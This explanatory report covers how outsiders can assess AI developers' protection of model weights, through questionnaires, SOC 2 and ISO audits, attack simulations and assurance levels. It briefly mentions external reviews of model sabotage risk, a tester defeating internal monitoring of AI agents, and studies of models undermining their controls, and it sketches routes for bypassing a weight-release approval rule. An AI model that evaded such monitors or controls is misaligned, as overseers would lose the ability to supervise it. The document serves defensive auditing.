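A law can hold a developer to its own promises about securing weights, but someone still has to check whether the developer keeps them. Illinois's yearly audits won't start until 2028. For now, customers, investors and regulators mostly see evidence that companies already collect to sell cloud services, such as questionnaires, audit reports and certificates. Most of it concerns customers' data, and little of it comes from anyone who has tried to copy the weights.

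### What each kind of evidence covers

| Evidence | Who examines | Period | Systems in scope | Does the assessor try to reach the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-CAIQ questionnaire | The supplier itself | The day it answers | Services the supplier chooses | No |
| SOC 2 report | An accountancy firm | One date (Type I) or usually 6–12 months (Type II) | The system the company describes | Not required |
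| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | A certification body | Three years, with yearly visits | Whatever the scope statement names | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | Three years, with yearly visits | The company's management of AI, within a stated scope | Not required |
| FedRAMP authorization | An independent assessor, then a government agency | First assessment, then continuing checks | One cloud service | Only if the penetration test includes them |
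| Penetration test | Hired specialists | Days to weeks | An agreed list of systems | Only if the rules make them a target |
| Attack simulation | An outside team | Weeks to months | Any route the rules allow | Yes, if the weights are the goal |

The AI-CAIQ is the Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire on its AI Controls Matrix, and version 1.1 has 320 questions, according to Bregkou. As with the old federal self-attestations, the supplier writes the answers. A developer can truthfully answer that it restricts access to its models without mentioning that 400 researchers have access. The Alliance publishes the answers in its STAR Registry, so customers can at least compare suppliers and hold them to their answers. But THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025) reports that earlier self-assessments for cloud services varied in quality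 and that users often had to interpret them.

The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme has two levels, the first of which is the self-assessment. A supplier can add a badge called Valid-AI-ted by passing an automated check, in which the Alliance uses AI to score the answers for completeness and other qualities. The check covers only the answers, not the supplier's systems, so a detailed false answer could score well.

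Level 2 involves an outside auditor, but customers should find out what the auditor examined. When the level launched in November 2025, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and a Valid-AI-ted score, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. This meant that an auditor checked how the company managed AI, while software scored its answers about specific controls. Companies can now also qualify through ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the extra controls under one of these routes as "implemented and assessed", and customers should ask who assessed them and how.

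SOC 2 reports follow criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers whether a company's controls were suitably designed on a given date, and a Type II report covers whether those controls worked over a period. Filipsson (2025), a consultant's guide to Anthropic's report, lists five criteria: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. The auditor tests the controls the company describes, so if the description includes no specific control on weights, the auditor may never test one.

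For an ISO certificate, the auditor checks that the company assesses its risks, chooses controls and follows its own procedures. FedRAMP is more prescriptive. In its traditional process, an independent assessor tests a long list of SP 800-53 controls and tries to break into the service. The test covers the systems inside an agreed boundary, which depends on where the government's data goes. That boundary may include the servers that run a model for federal customers, but there is little reason for it to include the cluster that trained the model.

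Penetration testers look for ways into a system. In an attack simulation, the team also has a goal, such as copying a particular file, and the staff who have to detect the attack usually aren't warned. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that active attacks often reveal more about security than checklists do, because testers combine small weaknesses that look harmless separately. Anthropic's October 2024 plans included simulated attacks by outside experts, including scenarios with dishonest insiders and compromised suppliers, but set no pass mark.

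The effort behind a test matters as much as its result. Three testers working for two weeks put in six person-weeks. An attack at RAND's OC3 level, with ten people working for half a year, would take about 260. If the testers fail to reach the weights, they have shown only that about 2% of the effort of such an attack wasn't enough. An assessor judging a claim to SL3 should therefore give the testers a head start, such as an ordinary engineer's account, so that they don't spend most of their time getting one.

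### How to read a certificate

**Scope.** Anthropic's support page lists ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and both types of SOC 2 report. The page covers Anthropic's commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its programming interface, and refers users of consumer products to another page. Carahsoft's *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude* (2026), a listing for a Texas state programme, is more specific and places all processing for the Claude Developer Platform in Anthropic's "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment". In 2025, OpenAI's security pages similarly tied its SOC 2 report to its programming interface and the business versions of ChatGPT.

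Customers can learn from these descriptions where their prompts go, but not whether the audits covered the clusters where researchers train and modify models. The certificates may well cover more than the web pages suggest, which a reader can check by asking for the scope statement and comparing it with the developer's own list of places that hold weights. For example, if the list has a training cluster, a research cluster, a checkpoint store, a backup site and the production servers, a certificate that covers only the production servers leaves out four of the five places a thief could try.

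In an April 2026 incident, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report. The key gave access to models including the restricted Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. The contractors didn't reach any weights. But they came in through the vendors' environment, which a customer reading about the production service would have had no reason to consider.

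**Excluded controls.** Each ISO/IEC 27001 certificate has a *Statement of Applicability*, in which the company lists the standard's 93 reference controls and justifies any that it leaves out. *What Certifications Anthropic Holds*, a guide by the consultancy Claude Implementation, advises customers to request this document and to check that the certifier is accredited and the certificate is still valid. A SOC 2 report can also leave out the controls of a company's suppliers, which auditors call a carve-out. If a developer rents its training cluster, the report may not cover the technicians who repair it, so the reader also needs the cloud provider's report.

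A Type II report lists the auditor's tests and any failures, which are called exceptions. For example, an auditor might find that the company removed access late for 2 of 25 former employees, and still conclude that its controls worked well overall. That conclusion is reasonable for most customers, but someone concerned about weights also needs to know whether either of the two could read a checkpoint, because a thief needs only one copy. An ISO certificate doesn't list such findings, so the reader has to ask for the audit report, which the company may refuse to share.

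Some of the underlying documents are public. Anthropic offers its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate through its Trust Center, and the Cloud Security Alliance says it was among the first companies to post one in the STAR Registry. Posting the certificate did not by itself earn a STAR for AI level.

### One approval rule under four tests

Take the rule from the earlier example, under which weights may leave approved servers only after two people other than the requester agree. SP 800-53A, NIST's guide for assessors, offers three methods: examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, and testing mechanisms. An assessor can apply these to the rule in three steps and then add an attempt to get around it. In this invented case, the developer passes two tests and fails two:

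| Test | What the assessor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Reads the rule, checks its owner and date, and asks engineers to explain it | Pass: the rule is clear and staff know it |
| System configuration | Inspects the storage settings and requests a file with only one approval | Pass: the system refuses |
| Access logs | Compares releases with approvals over three months | Fail: 3 of 412 releases have no approval |
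| Authorised bypass | Gives testers an engineer's account and asks them to obtain a decoy file | Fail: they restore a backup to an unprotected folder and copy it from there |

A policy shows only what the company intends. Reading a storage system's settings shows that the company built the rule into that system, but in this case the backup system has its own settings, and nobody thought to apply the rule there.

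Auditors often examine a sample for the log test. If they picked 25 of the 412 releases at random, they would miss all three bad ones 83% of the time. Sampling makes sense when a person has to read each record. But a short program can match every release to its approvals in seconds, so an assessor should ask for the complete logs.

Logs can appear complete even if the system never recorded the important events. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran traffic from human-feedback vendors without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. An assessor who looked only for flagged exchanges would have found none in about 133 million. To avoid the same mistake with weights, the assessor can release a harmless test file and check that the release appears in the log.

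The bypass test needs written permission from a senior manager, a decoy containing random data, and a contact inside the company who can stop the test if it threatens a real training run. The security team shouldn't know the date. Since the rule exists to stop insiders, the testers should start with an insider's access and look for routes the rule's author overlooked. They might restore a backup, add a server to the approved list, or run their own code on a machine that has already loaded the model.

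After the developer closes the backup route, the testers should try again. Even if ten independent attempts all failed, the chance of success on each could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. But a single success would show that the controls can be bypassed, regardless of the policy and settings, so the bypass test deserves the most weight of the four.

### What outside reviewers have seen

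Published outside reviews of leading developers have mostly concerned how models behave and have covered weight security only peripherally. METR has had some of the best access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, and Anthropic (2025) asked the reviewers to judge whether the redactions were justified. For its review of the successor report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version with five passages omitted from the public one. Both reviews concerned the risk that a model might sabotage its developer or others.

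Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has an appendix on weight security, but METR reviewed only the report's section on automated research. In the appendix, Anthropic lists ten controls, including two-person approval, hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts, and a ban on unapproved software on employees' devices. It says it has "attempted to broadly align" its security programme with SOC 2 and the two ISO standards, which is a weaker claim than saying an auditor tested the ten controls. Anthropic notes that it removed some text from the entry on two-person approval for public safety.

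The August 2026 report again lists ten controls. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them and didn't say which six, according to ai.rud.is. So an outsider can't tell whether two-person approval has an exception or, if it does, whether the exception covers a rarely used test system or every administrator.

In one review that did involve an attack, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems for AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, METR reports. This is good evidence that outside attackers find flaws that don't appear in a company's own documents. But the exercise tested the supervision of agents, so it is weak evidence about whether a thief could copy the weights. In an April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic also disclosed errors it had found itself in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security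 processes. It considered them tolerable for that model but not for much more capable ones.

Other developers have also let outsiders examine similar areas. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot that gave METR access to their most capable internal models to study the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work inside the company, examining alignment, safeguards and monitoring (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review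 of OpenAI's alignment tests.

These projects are worthwhile, but an investor can't infer from outsiders being "embedded" at OpenAI that they have checked the security of the weights. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, and researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors. Apollo Research did obtain the right to explain publicly the limits on its work, which will help readers judge its findings.

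The December 2026 security reviews come closest to assessing weight security as a whole. Anthropic could address its own objection to them by giving RAND or another reviewer access to its internal systems. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. It had not done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

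Companies' internal checks may be no stronger. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of twelve developers' safety frameworks earned no credit for involving internal auditors.

### Grading the assurance

A customer who hears that a developer "passed an audit" needs to know how hard the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of whole companies, including their protection of weights:

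| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the audit could find | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One AI system, selected documents, some staff | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Internal records, past incidents, staff across the company | Gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | $1 million or more |
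| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

The levels measure how confident an auditor can be in the findings, not how good the security is. An auditor could conclude from an AAL-3 audit, with high confidence, that a company's weights are easy to steal. A useful report would therefore combine this scale with RAND's security levels, for example by finding at AAL-2 that a developer meets SL3.

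Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic among the first audits at AAL-1. At AAL-1, auditors mostly take a company's statements at face value, so they would probably accept the two-approval rule in the example above. At AAL-2, they would look for direct evidence and might find the three unapproved releases if the areas they sampled included storage. AAL-3 seemed very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible when the paper appeared in January 2026.

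The paper warns of a mistake that affects weights in particular, which is auditing only a company's public service. That service can have strong logins and careful monitoring while the company's weight storage and research systems are much weaker, and an accurate report on the service would miss those weaknesses. The paper also says findings should lapse when the conditions behind them change, since a company may change its models, software or settings within days.

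A $1 million audit is a small expense for a frontier developer, equal to 0.25% of the $400 million that SL4 cost in the earlier example. Independence may be harder to secure. The auditors of Enron and Wirecard missed enormous frauds, and Brundage and colleagues blame such failures partly on auditors' dependence on a few large clients. Auditors of frontier AI would also have only a few large clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest that at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company should pay. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI and would gain from more auditing, but their argument about payment goes against that interest.

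### Whether certified organisations suffer fewer breaches

Two certification schemes have favourable results, but the results come from the bodies that promote them. The UK government reports that organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its scheme for basic security, make 92% fewer insurance claims. HITRUST, which certifies many American healthcare companies, has reported that 0.64% of its certified environments had a breach over 2022 and 2023, a figure that relies on customers to report their breaches.

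Neither figure comes from an experiment that assigned certification at random, so careful companies may be more likely to get certified. As an invented example, suppose 2% of careful companies and 10% of careless ones suffer a breach each year, and certification has no effect. If 80% of certified companies are careful, against 30% of the rest, certified companies would have a breach rate of 3.6%, which is 53% lower than the 7.6% rate among the rest.

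Basic controls stop many common attacks, so some of the reported benefit is probably real. It would come mainly from stopping attackers like those in OC1 and OC2, who look for easy targets. It is little evidence of how well the controls would work against a foreign intelligence service that wants one company's weights.

A similar comparison among frontier developers isn't possible yet, because there are few of them and no confirmed thefts. If ten developers had each gone three years without a theft, the true risk could still be almost 10% per developer per year, at 95% confidence. That assumes they would have noticed any theft. Attack simulations are more informative because developers can learn from the failures they produce without waiting for a real theft.

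### The case for keeping details secret

Developers have a good reason to withhold some of what assessors find, because a thief who knows which six controls have caveats can skip the other four and save weeks of probing. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic omitted specific weaknesses in its monitoring from the public August report to keep them out of search engines and AI training data. Withholding these details is sensible if the company hasn't fixed the weaknesses.

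The argument for secrecy is weaker for the general design of the controls. Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a system works and lacks only the key. A state with a recruit inside the company may already know a good deal about the design. Secrecy also protects a company from embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell whether a redaction was made for that reason or for security.

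An independent reviewer who has read the full text can help readers judge whether the redactions matter. METR's report on the four developers includes a statement that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to company boards, and in some cases regulators, while the public gets a summary.

Such a summary could reveal a lot about how well weights are protected without helping a thief. A developer might publish that eight outside testers, starting with an engineer's account, spent three months trying to copy decoy weights from its research cluster. It could add that they succeeded once and that the same route failed when they tried it again six weeks later, while keeping the route confidential.
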